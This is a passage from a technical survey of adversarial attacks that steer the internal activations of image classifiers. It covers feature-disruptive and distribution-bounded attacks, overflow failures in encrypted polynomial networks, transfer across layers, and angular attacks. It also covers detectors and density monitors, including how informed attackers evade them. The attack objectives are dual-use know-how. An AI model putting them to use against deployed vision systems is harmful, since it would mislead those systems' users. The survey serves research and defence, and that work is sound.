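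Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using descriptors are easier to attack, but their comparison partly reflects different criteria for success. An attack on the complete network has to make it rank the target above 2,621 other people, while a descriptor system accepts any image whose descriptor is within a fixed distance of the template. The researchers set that distance so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass. For the system based on cosine distance, the limit was 0.1544, which allows an angle of up to 32 degrees between descriptor and template, so a fairly rough copy was enough.

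The failures against the complete network also mostly involved the same 41 to 45 people, whichever photograph the attack started from. Rozsa and colleagues suspect the network has trouble recognising these people in general. If so, even a good copy of the template might not produce the right label.

### Reversing the balance between units

The Feature Disruptive Attack needs no guide image. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, divide the units of a layer into two groups according to their activations on the original image. At each position of the feature map, they take the mean activation across channels. Units above the mean form the strong group, and units below it form the weak group. The attack then weakens the strong group and strengthens the weak one by maximising

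$$\sum_{\ell}\Big(\log\|a_\ell^{\text{weak}}(x')\|_2 - \log\|a_\ell^{\text{strong}}(x')\|_2\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The sum covers every activation function in the network, and the groups stay fixed during the search. Ganeshan and colleagues reason that the strong units mostly support the current label. They admit that this is an approximation but found it worked in practice.

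The difference of logarithms depends only on the ratio between the two groups. Suppose the original activations at one position are (4, 1, 1, 0). Their mean is 1.5, so only the first unit is strong, and the ratio of weak to strong is 1.41 to 4, or 0.35. Changing the activations to (1, 4, 1, 0) would raise the ratio to 4.12 without changing their size or density. Multiplying all the original activations by 10 would leave the ratio at 0.35. The norm objectives used to make activations large would give the first two cases equal scores and the enlarged copy a higher one.

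Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three versions of projected gradient descent that act on the network's output. One lowers the score of the predicted label, one raises a rival label above it, and one promotes the least likely label. They counted changed labels and recorded where the new label had ranked before the attack and where the old label ranked afterwards. High rank numbers mean that the attack chose an unrelated label and removed the evidence for the original one. These are the results for ResNet-152, with a budget of 4 brightness levels and five steps.

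| Attack | Labels changed | Old rank of the new label | New rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the predicted label | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Raise a rival label | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Promote the least likely label | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

FDA changed slightly fewer labels than two of the output attacks but was the only method to score highly on both ranks. On PNASNet-Large, a deeper network, it also changed the most labels, 99.0% compared with at most 92.6% for the other methods. The original label ended at an average rank of 512, close to the 500 or so expected from a random ranking of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so on average the scores retained little sign of that label.

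FDA also changed the internal representations more than the output attacks did. Just before the final layer of ResNet-152, the cosine distance between the original and altered representations was 0.81 for FDA and 0.37 to 0.60 for the output attacks, with a budget of 8 levels and ten steps. An output attack can succeed by changing activations in the last layers just enough to change the label, while much of the original image's information remains.

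This difference showed up when Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a captioning system that used a further-trained copy of Inception-V3. They made the attack images using the original Inception-V3, without access to the captioning system. The output attacks lowered a standard score of agreement with human captions from 103 to between 47 and 49. FDA lowered it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 that the system scored on white noise.

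FDA gives the attacker only loose control. It sets the direction in which two groups of units should move, but any pattern with the right ratio between the groups is equally good, including one where a single weak unit becomes very large. Ganeshan and colleagues do not report activation density, so their results do not show whether strengthening the weak group makes more units active.

### Limiting each neuron by its own distribution

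Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, use the distribution of activations as a limit instead of a goal. Their attack changes the label but allows each neuron in a chosen layer to move only a short way through the distribution of its values on the training images. The attack doesn't limit pixel changes directly. They hope that an image with almost normal internal values will look almost normal to people, even if some pixels change a lot.

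They first tried allowing every neuron to change by the same fixed amount, which gave very noisy images. To see the problem, suppose the values of neurons A and B follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 for A and 10 for B, and both neurons are at 0 on the original image.

| Limit | Neuron A may move between | Neuron B may move between |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed change of 1 | −1 and 1 (16th to 84th percentile) | −1 and 1 (46th to 54th percentile) |
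| 10 percentile points | −0.25 and 0.25 | −2.5 and 2.5 |

With the fixed limit, neuron A can cover two thirds of its usual values, while neuron B can barely change. No other fixed limit solves this, because any limit tight enough for A keeps B almost constant. A percentile limit lets each neuron cover the same share of its own usual values.

If $C_i$ is the cumulative distribution of neuron $i$, meaning the share of training values below a given number, and $y_i$ is the neuron's value on the original image, Xu and colleagues allow the new value to lie between

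$$C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\epsilon,\,0)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\epsilon,\,1)\big)$$

The interval depends on the neuron's current value as well as its spread, so scaling a fixed limit by each neuron's standard deviation would not be equivalent. If neuron A starts at 2, which is the 98th percentile, a limit of 10 percentile points lets it fall to 1.16. It can rise to the end of the distribution, which means there is no upper limit for an exact bell curve, while for recorded training values the limit is the largest of them. Xu and colleagues accept wide limits in the tails because they expect the network to be insensitive to changes there. This argument would not hold for a system that fails when one value becomes too large.

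Xu and colleagues place the limit just before a ReLU, where the values are closer to a bell curve. A limit after the ReLU would miss changes to neurons whose pre-activations stay negative, even if the attacker changed the image a great deal. In a residual network, the limit has to come after the skip connection rejoins the main path. When they limited only the main path, changes passed through the skip connection unchecked and the images looked unnatural.

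The search combines the classification loss with a penalty that grows when a neuron's activation leaves its allowed interval. Xu and colleagues use a polynomial penalty that stays finite, so activations can go outside the interval but are penalized for it. The usual penalty for such problems becomes infinite at the boundary, which is unsuitable here because one small step can switch on ReLUs and push an activation past it. The constrained neurons can also belong to a separate reference network, which worked best in their tests.

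The attack succeeded 95% of the time on ImageNet, and people in a study could not easily tell the altered images from the originals at a glance. In one published example, the largest pixel change was 58 levels, far more than most pixel attacks allow. However, the images' normal appearance does not prove that percentiles measure what people notice, because the changes also tend to follow shapes already in the image, where they are harder to see.

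None of this gives a layer a chosen distribution. An earlier method that Xu and colleagues describe comes closer by changing the mean and spread of whole feature maps, which in effect alters the image's style. People in their study easily recognised images from attacks of this kind, even at a success rate of 80%.

### Pushing a value out of its range

The polynomials that replace activation functions in encrypted networks are accurate only within preset intervals, so a single value outside its interval may ruin the output, whether an attacker causes it or it happens by chance. A ReLU stays at zero for every negative input, but any non-constant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity in both directions.

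A polynomial of degree 2 is enough to show the effect. On the interval from −3 to 3, the best such replacement for the ReLU is

$$p(x) = \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{x^2}{6}$$

Its error there is never more than 0.19.

| Input | ReLU | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.19 |
| −10 | 0 | 11.9 |
| −30 | 0 | 135 |

An input of −10 should switch the unit off, but the polynomial gives 11.9, which can push units in the next layer out of their intervals too. If each later layer applied the same polynomial to the result, the value would grow to 30, then 160, then more than 4,000. Real systems need much smaller errors, so they use higher-degree polynomials, up to degree 247 in the networks of Kern and colleagues, and these diverge faster outside the interval. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree 118, a typical building block for such approximations, stays between −1 and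 1 inside its interval but exceeds $10^{22}$ at a point 10% beyond the end.

This growth causes errors because the encryption stores numbers only up to a fixed size, and larger ones wrap around, like a mileage counter that returns to zero. The server cannot detect the error because it never sees the values, so the error appears only when the user decrypts the answer. A value slightly outside its interval may still fit, but on a sample of MNIST images, every case that Kern and colleagues checked in the real encrypted computation led to an arithmetic error.

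Engineers usually choose the intervals by running sample images through the network and recording the lowest and highest pre-activations, sometimes with a safety margin. To find inputs that break these intervals, Kern and colleagues use projected gradient descent to maximise

$$\sum_{\ell}\ \max_j\ \big|\,f_{\ell,j}(\gamma(x,\delta)) - m_{\ell,j}\,\big|$$

Here $f_{\ell,j}$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_{\ell,j}$ is the centre of its interval. The paper does not define the index of its sum, and this version sums over layers. The function $\gamma$ alters an image $x$ by a small rotation and shift and some noise, and $\delta$ sets the amounts. The search runs on the original network because gradients through the polynomials are unstable. The original is a good substitute because its pre-activations stay close to those of the polynomial network until a pre-activation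 leaves its interval.

Kern and colleagues search for failures as an audit. They are concerned about honest users who send a legitimate image and get a useless answer, so they limit the search to changes that could occur by accident. They found failures in the digit network without a search, by setting its intervals on MNIST and then running it on another collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service.

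| Network | Failures on new data, unaltered | Failures after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (tabular data) | 0% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 0% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 0% | 46.70% |

Each failure leaves an image without a correct answer, so the larger CIFAR-10 network could be right on at most 53.3% of these altered images. Kern and colleagues call it the deeper of the two, but both have four hidden layers, and the larger one has about 1.8 times as many units. The extra units give more chances for a failure, but they explain little of the difference, because if units failed independently and equally often, the rate would rise only from 0.10% to about 0.19%. The two networks must also differ in how close their units come to the ends of their intervals, though we cannot see this from the overall rates.

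The results also do not show which layers fail, because an image counts once if any unit in any layer leaves its interval. Perturbations tend to grow with depth, which could make deeper layers more likely to fail, but the sampled intervals also adapt to each layer's values. Recording the first layer to fail for each image would show where failures begin.

The objective has a weakness similar to a fixed limit on every neuron, because it measures distance from the centre of an interval but ignores the interval's width. A value of 9 in an interval from −10 to 10 scores higher than a value of 2 in an interval from −1 to 1, although only the second is out of range. Dividing each distance by half the interval's width would fix this, because any score above 1 would then mean a failure. A search with that objective might find more failures than the audit did.

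### One extreme value or many correct ones

An overflow happens if any unit in a layer leaves its range, whereas a perfect copy of a target pattern requires every unit to have the right value. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units. If each has a 1% chance of leaving its range, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. If each has a 99% chance of matching its target, the chance that all of them do is only 0.004%.

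Real units are not independent, and real imitation tolerates errors, as the 32-degree limit for faces shows. But a single unit contributes very little to a copy. If all 4,096 units of FC7 were equally far from their targets, fully correcting one would remove only 0.02% of the squared distance. Copying a guide therefore requires an objective that accounts for every unit. The squared distance does this by giving each unit a gradient proportional to its remaining error.

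To cause overflow, the attacker can target the most promising unit and ignore conflicts between kernels. In the earlier example of 64 perpendicular kernels, a patch that matches one kernel gets a response from it eight times as large as a patch of the same length that matches all 64 equally.

Pushing activations to an extreme is the correct objective when one value beyond a limit is enough to cause the harm and going further never undoes it. Encrypted networks with polynomial activations meet both conditions, as does other fixed-range arithmetic if its numbers wrap around. If the hardware instead caps values at the largest one it can store, a single extreme value may do little damage.

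The same objective is wrong for imitation, because overshooting the target increases the distance, and inefficient for density, because a unit counts as soon as it is above zero. Large activations often change the label, as they did with the perturbations built without training images, but not always, because the label depends on how the class scores compare and larger activations can also raise the original class's score.

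## Which depth gives the most transferable attacks?

An adversarial input built on a surrogate model also fools the target when it exploits a weakness the two networks share, rather than one specific to the surrogate's weights. Networks trained on similar images for the same task can share weaknesses because they learn some of the same features and place the boundaries between classes in similar positions.

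An ordinary attack on the surrogate's output doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a repeated version of FGSM on ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the resulting images, but VGG-16 misclassified only 36.5%.

Targeting an earlier layer might help an attack transfer. The first layers detect edges and colours that nearly every image network uses, but many later layers turn these into a label, so a change in the first layers may not lead to any particular class. The last layers almost determine the label, but they have adapted to the surrogate's classifier. This suggests that the best layer is in between, though experiments have found it at quite different depths.

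### Copying a target image on a surrogate

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adapted the idea of copying another image's activations to networks the attacker cannot see. Like the method of Sabour and colleagues, their Activation Attack reduces the distance between two images' activations in one layer, but it uses a surrogate network and a guide image from the class the attacker wants. The search takes ten steps, with momentum to smooth out directions that change from step to step. The attack relies on other networks having similar features and similar directions from one class to another.

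The table compares the attack from its best layer with a momentum attack on the surrogate's output. Both could change each pixel by up to 0.07 of the brightness range, about 18 levels, and the target was always ResNet-50.

| Surrogate and dataset | Attack | Any wrong label | The chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Output | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
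| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Output | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| | Activation Attack | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Output | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On ImageNet, the Activation Attack caused many more errors but hardly ever produced the chosen label. Poor transfer only partly explains this. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, the attack produced the chosen label for just 20% of images even on the surrogate, where the output attack succeeded almost every time. Ten steps towards a single image were often too few to reach the chosen class among 1,000. When the Activation Attack succeeded on the surrogate, the label carried over to ResNet-50 in 8.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the output attack.

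On CIFAR-10, the best layer for transfer was the last one before the classifier in DenseNet-121 and a middle one in VGG-19. On ImageNet, the best layer of DenseNet-121 was much earlier. For a given surrogate, the curve of attack success against depth had the same shape for every target network, so an attacker can find a good layer by testing on a second network of their own, without querying the real target.

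Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a property of the surrogate that would predict the best layer to attack. Good layers to attack separated the classes well, meaning that activations were more alike within a class than between classes. But the best-separated layer wasn't always the best one to attack, and they call their results inconclusive. They then used class separation and how far the attack moved the images to choose a layer in advance for networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Attacking the chosen layer of DenseNet-121 produced the desired label about 10 percentage points more often than attacking the output, averaged over five target networks. They did not test the other layers on those targets, so a better one may exist.

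### Aiming at a class instead of one image

The obvious remedy for the ImageNet problem is to aim for any activations typical of the class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, did this by training a small auxiliary classifier for each class and layer. It takes the activations $f_l(x)$ of layer $l$ and estimates the probability that they came from an image of that class. The strongest version of their feature-distribution attack maximises

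$$p\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid f_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

The first term moves the activations towards the target class, and the second moves them away from their original values. The second term, the relative difference defined earlier, raised success considerably even though its weight $\eta$ was only one millionth. This may be because the search uses only the direction of each gradient. Once the auxiliary classifier gives the target class a probability close to 1, its gradient nearly vanishes, so even a tiny second term can determine the next step.

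The table shows results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Each cell lists the share of images given any wrong label, then the share given the chosen label.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 45.5% / 2.2% | 44.3% / 2.9% |
| Target class only | 64.3% / 18.1% | 56.4% / 12.6% |
| Target class, and away from the original class | 91.9% / 23.4% | 87.3% / 15.9% |
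| Target class, and away from the original activations | 81.7% / 30.9% | 82.6% / 24.3% |

The best layer also changed. The next table converts the layer numbers in both papers into positions in the network. DenseNet-121 has 58 small blocks, ResNet-50 has 16, and VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers.

| Attack | Surrogate and dataset | Best position |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | block 58 of 58 |
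| Activation Attack | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | convolution 9 of 16 |
| Activation Attack | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | block 18 of 58 |
| Feature distribution | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | block 42 of 58 |
| Feature distribution | ResNet-50, ImageNet | block 12 of 16 |
| Feature distribution | VGG-19, ImageNet | convolution 14 of 16 |

"Middle layers" is therefore a loose description, since the best positions range from about a third of the way through the network to the very end of its blocks. DenseNet-121 on ImageNet appears twice, with best positions 24 blocks apart, so the best depth depends on the attacker's objective as well as the network. The measure of success also matters. For the Activation Attack on ImageNet, the layer was chosen mainly by how many errors the attack caused, because it so rarely produced the target label.

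Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues propose that success peaks where a network's features stop describing the images in general and start to serve its own classifier. If the peak were the only evidence for this changeover, the explanation would be circular, but they also made two separate measurements. They compared the auxiliary classifiers with the surrogate's final output and found that the two began to agree much more closely just after the best layer. They also used auxiliary classifiers to follow the perturbations through both networks:

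- Attacks on early layers made the activations resemble the target class in those layers, but the resemblance faded with depth. They still caused many errors, since small differences can grow with depth without leading to a particular class.
- Attacks on the last layers had their largest effect at the end of the surrogate, but often not at the end of the target network.
- Attacks on the best layers had a large effect throughout both networks.

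VGG-19 was a poor surrogate at every depth. In the ten-class tests, its best attack produced the chosen label in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 34% for DenseNet-121. VGG-19's layers also separated the classes less well. For this attacker, choosing a better surrogate would have helped more than finding the best layer in VGG-19.

A follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), uses more than one layer and also describes an objective that requires the surrogate's final output to be the target class.

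### Enlarging an existing attack at one layer

The Intermediate Level Attack needs neither a target image nor auxiliary classifiers. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start with an adversarial image $x'$ that some other method has produced on the surrogate. They treat the change it causes in layer $l$ as a rough guide to a direction that also works on other networks. Then they return to the original image $x$ and look for a new image $x''$ that moves the layer further in that direction. If $F_l$ is the output of layer $l$, they maximise

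$$\Delta y''_l \cdot \Delta y'_l, \qquad \Delta y'_l = F_l(x')-F_l(x), \quad \Delta y''_l = F_l(x'')-F_l(x)$$

This score is the length of the new change's projection onto the old one, multiplied by a constant. Suppose the first attack changed two values in a layer by (3, 1). A new change of (6, 2) scores 20, and (8, −1) scores 23 because its greater length outweighs its slight change in direction. A change of (0, 15) is much larger than either but scores only 15, because most of it is in another direction. The budget limits only the change to the pixels, which leaves room to enlarge the change inside the network.

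To choose the layer, Huang and colleagues run the attack once for each candidate. For each run, they plot the size of the new change relative to the old one, $\|\Delta y''\|/\|\Delta y'\|$, at every layer. They pick the latest candidate whose curve still has a peak. This rule requires only the surrogate. For three of the four surrogates on CIFAR-10, it selected the layer that transferred best. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, it selected layer 9 when layer 3 was best, but layer 9 was at most 1.3 percentage points worse when the starting attack used momentum.

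The gains are easiest to judge with that momentum attack, because both methods then had the same number of steps. Twenty steps of the momentum attack reduced the target networks' accuracy to between 31% and 45%. Replacing the last ten steps with the Intermediate Level Attack reduced it to between 27% and 38%, an average improvement of about 6 points. The improvement was much larger when starting from a Carlini–Wagner attack. For example, the Intermediate Level Attack lowered accuracy from 85% to 42% for transfer between ResNet-18 and SENet-18. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find a small perturbation, so much of this gain may come from using more of the allowed perturbation size.

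On ImageNet, the method also improved two attacks designed for transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it lowered Inception-v4's accuracy from 36% to 15% under one attack and from 50% to 27% under the other. It used an early layer, the last convolution before Inception-v3's repeated modules.

Huang and colleagues explain the best depth by two effects that favour later layers and one that counts against the last few. First, they estimated a good transfer direction by attacking several networks at once, and the direction of an ordinary attack on the surrogate was closer to this estimate in later layers. Second, the projection treats the boundary between classes as flat, which becomes more accurate as fewer ReLUs remain between the layer and the output. In the last layers, however, the surrogate's boundary is flatter than the one many networks would share, so a direction that is ideal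 for the surrogate may fail on the other networks.

Two tests support parts of this account. In the first, starting from the perturbation that fooled several networks helped most in the early layers, where the ordinary direction had been a poor guide. In the second, three layers were added to the end of ResNet-18, with and without activation functions. With activation functions, transfer deteriorated less towards the end of the network, as expected, but was worse earlier on. This result supports the claim about very flat boundaries but does not show that extra curvature helps overall.

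### When the attacker has only the first layers

An attacker may have part of the target network, because companies and researchers publish trained networks as feature extractors and others add their own final layers. In *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (NeurIPS 2023), Ghose, Gupta and colleagues asked whether the first $K$ layers are enough to attack the whole network, without using the network's output or the image's label.

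The angular attack uses a side effect of batch normalisation. Before the learned scale and shift, each of the $d$ values in a layer has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across ordinary images, so the layer's average squared norm is $d$. If the values are nearly independent, the activation vectors of almost all images lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ centred on zero. The natural way to change an image's representation as much as possible is then to turn it towards the opposite side of the sphere.

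The attack does this by lowering the cosine similarity between the original values $z^0$ and the current values $z^t$:

$$\frac{z^0 \cdot z^t}{\|z^0\|\,\|z^t\|}$$

The two vectors start out identical, so their similarity is at its maximum and has zero gradient. The attacker therefore spends the first steps reducing the norm of $z^t$, which moves it off its starting point, and then switches to changing the angle between the vectors. Each step combines the gradients from the last two layers available to the attacker.

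Ghose and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 using the first three quarters of each network, a budget of 0.03 and 40 steps. This reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70% to 23% for ResNet-18 and from 78% to 5% for ResNet-152. The best of several earlier attacks on internal layers, including both of Inkawhich's methods, left accuracies of 30% and 8%. PGD, which used the whole network and the correct labels, reduced both to less than 0.1%, so attacking with less information was still less effective.

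How much of the network the attacker needs depends on the budget. These are the accuracies of ResNet-34, which scores 73% without an attack:

| Blocks available to the attacker | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 54.5% | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| 10 of 16 | 26.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 12 of 16 | 6.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With the smallest perturbation budget, an attack is moderate at the eighth block and severe four blocks later. With the largest budget, going halfway through the network is enough for a severe attack. Deeper layers may help because their activation values are closer to independent, which the argument about the sphere requires. In ResNet-18, the average correlation between these values fell from 0.41 to 0.19 over three successive groups of blocks.

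Retraining the layers hidden from the attacker offered little protection. Ghose and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kept its earlier blocks fixed, and retrained the last group with a new classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The angular attack still reduced accuracy to 2.3%, while random noise with the same budget reduced it to 64%. An attacker who knows which public network a product builds on may not need to know anything about the added layers. But this attacker has the exact weights of the part under attack, so the result does not show that the attack would transfer to a separately trained network.

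The evidence that batch normalisation causes the weakness is mixed. On ResNets trained with Fixup, a method that avoids batch normalisation, the angular attack did no better than random noise, while FGSM worked as usual. However, the angular attack also succeeded on vision transformers, which split an image into square tiles and compare the tiles with each other. These networks use layer normalisation, which rescales all the values in a layer separately for each input. On ResNet-18, the attack was nearly as effective when moved to the layer just before batch normalisation, leaving accuracy at 27% instead of 23%. Some form of normalisation seems to matter, but it doesn't have to be batch normalisation.

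### Does the preference for middle layers still hold?

Recent work gives no strong reason to abandon middle layers when the surrogate is convolutional, but most of the evidence favouring those layers is old. Inkawhich, Huang and their colleagues compared their methods mainly with FGSM variants that attack the output, and output attacks have improved a great deal since. Wang and colleagues tested many output attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all with a perturbation limit of 16 levels and ten steps. The averages below come from the success rates they reported on individual networks.

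| Attack on ResNet-50's output | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 29% | 12% |
| With momentum | 50% | 23% |
| With momentum and gradients from nearby images | 65% | 47% |
| GRA, another way of computing the gradient | 83% | 63% |

None of these attacks targets a middle layer, so a feature-level method that beats the momentum attack may still be weaker than a good attack on the output. Wang and colleagues also found that some published transfer attacks fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions. Their benchmark compares complete methods, so a feature-level attack's score depends on its objective as well as its layer.

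Recent work on feature-level attacks usually keeps the layer fixed and refines the method used there. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) describes a group of attacks that weight each activation in one chosen layer by its importance to the label. The attacks average these weights over many distorted copies of the image, which should remove some of the surrogate's quirks, and then minimise the weighted sum of the activations. The methods differ mainly in how they distort the copies. Luo and colleagues mix in pieces of other images and disturb fine textures and edges, and they report better transfer than earlier methods. Their comparison supports careful weighting within a layer but doesn't test whether that layer is at the best depth.

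Two studies involving transformers favour other depths. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) trains a ResNet-50 surrogate to match a vision transformer's last-layer features before attacking the surrogate. It uses the last layer because the two networks' intermediate features differ too much. Matching overall features improved transfer by 3.6%, and also matching local regions raised the gain to 4.3%. This shows that last-layer features can help an attack transfer between architectures, but not that they work better than middle-layer features.

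*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) varied the attacked layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, while holding image distortion fixed. Attacks on the middle layers performed worst. The attacks were tested on DINOv2 itself, where they can succeed by exploiting features specific to that model, so a different layer could work best against other networks.

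The choice of surrogate may again matter more than the choice of layer. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that an attack built on features from DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, had the highest success rate on all eight defended networks. These included convolutional networks and transformers, and the attack's success rates on them were only 12% to 26%.

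Making a transformer output a chosen label is even harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which attacks many regions of an image at once, raised the average success rate on three transformer-based networks from 0.6% to 1.0% in its weakest comparison and from 2.8% to 7.7% in its strongest. Visformer, which combines convolutions with a transformer, was much easier to attack than the other two.

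## Can a defender detect or limit steered activations?

The operator of a network can read every value inside it, which many attackers cannot. But when a suspicious image arrives, the operator has no clean version of it, and so cannot use the earlier measures of growth, which compare an original image with its altered copy.

### A score from disagreement between layers

Yun and colleagues built a detector that works without the clean version. For each of several layers, they train a small network to reconstruct that layer's values from the last internal representation, using only ordinary images. On ordinary images, the reconstruction errors are similar across layers. Several attacks instead produce one or a few much larger errors, presumably because the layers no longer fit together in the usual way. If $e_k$ is the squared error at layer $k$ and there are $n$ such layers, the recovery score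 is

$$\mathrm{RT} = \big(\ln n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

The softmax turns the errors into shares that add up to 1, and $H$ is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. The first factor is therefore zero when all layers have the same error, and close to $\ln n$ when one layer's share is close to 1. With three layers, errors of (3, 3, 3) give a score of 0, while errors of (1, 1, 7), which have the same average, give 1.17.

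This score can't cover the final step, from the last representation to the class scores, because there is no later layer to reconstruct from. Instead, the detector runs the network again on a few slightly altered copies of the image and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the internal values. It gives this result more weight when the network was unsure of its original answer. Yun and colleagues tune the alterations so that predictions on ordinary images stay stable, which makes unstable predictions easier to detect.

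To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each against the scores of ordinary images, converts the rank to a position on a standard bell curve, and adds the squares of the two positions. A score higher than 97.5% of ordinary ones becomes 1.96 and adds 3.84 to the total. A score lower than 97.5% of them becomes -1.96 and adds the same amount.

The alarm threshold is set using a separate set of ordinary images. With 999 images and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. This keeps the rate at or below 5% on average over possible calibration sets, if future images come from the same source. In a test with 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for evaluation, the actual rate was 5.58%.

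Yun and colleagues' detector identified standard attacks well. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random ordinary one. On a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack, but 95.95% for Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, it ranged from 99.99% for PGD down to 91.2% for Carlini–Wagner. Against Carlini–Wagner, each of the detector's two scores did better alone (92.2% and 94.1%) than the two combined.

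The paper's title describes the overhead as "minimal", which is fair compared with earlier detectors. The added networks have 2.59 million parameters, while BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large pre-trained model, has 20.6 million. However, the added networks still have about one and a half times as many parameters as ResNet-110 itself.

A more basic problem is that the detector can flag an energy attack only after the attack has wasted the energy, because it needs the last layer's output. It also needs extra runs of the network, which use more energy. Its alarm could still help an operator block the sender, but Yun and colleagues tested the detector only on attacks that change the label.

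### Testing against informed attackers

Attackers can make an input's activations statistically similar to those of natural inputs, so a detector needs testing against attackers who know how it works. Yun and colleagues ran two such tests on the CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of images on which the attack failed, because the predicted label didn't change or because the detector caught the input.

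| Attack with knowledge of the detector | At 5% false alarms | At 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| PGD against the label and the combined score | 20.7–23.4% | 68.5–74.8% |

The second attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the images at a false-alarm rate that a real service might tolerate. An AUC close to 100% against uninformed attackers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop informed ones. The detector does make the attacker's job harder, because on 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the change that best promoted a wrong label conflicted with the change that best lowered the recovery score. But a search can often find an image that achieves both goals.

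Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the share of failed attacks to about 93% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The classifier probably accounts for much of this result, because BEYOND improved from 19% to 93% when Yun and colleagues combined it with the same kind of classifier.

### Monitoring activation density

A simpler monitor would count the non-zero activations and raise an alarm when there are too many. Hardware that skips zeros already has to identify them, so counting should take little extra work. The monitor could also stop a run early, since the first ten of ResNet-18's 17 ReLUs produce 89% of its activations. It is better suited to energy attacks, which have to increase the density of non-zero activations, than to attacks that change the predicted label. It would miss many of the latter because they can replace half of a layer's active units without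 changing its density.

Müller and Quiring didn't test such a monitor, but their averages give an idea of how it would perform. On ResNet-18, the 100 densest of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs have an average density of 0.680, and near-uniform noise averages 0.710. Fewer than 100 photographs can exceed 0.69, because otherwise the densest 100 would average more than 0.69. An alarm at 0.69 would therefore catch most of the noise images and flag less than 0.2% of photographs.

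Images from the two sponge searches average 0.668 and 0.672 on this network, so most of them would pass. On all seven networks, near-uniform noise is denser on average than the densest photographs. The genetic algorithm's images are denser than those photographs on six networks, and the norm-based search's images are denser on only three.

Even a 0.2% false-alarm rate can be too high. A service that receives a million legitimate images and 100 attack images could get up to 2,000 false alarms for 100 real ones. An attacker can also send the natural photographs that produce the densest activations, which is one of the two methods Müller and Quiring propose. No monitor can separate these from legitimate images by their content, because they are ordinary photographs.

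The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of images a camera usually takes. Müller and Quiring point out that images with sky in the background or marine life under water are naturally uniform, and uniform images tend to produce dense activations. Drones and underwater cameras routinely take such images, so a threshold chosen on ImageNet could flag a large share of them. Choosing the threshold on the camera's own images would reduce false alarms but also let through attack images with denser activations. Yun and colleagues found that their own detector flagged too many benign images after severe changes in the type of image. Recalibrating its threshold on the new type brought the false-alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in five tests.

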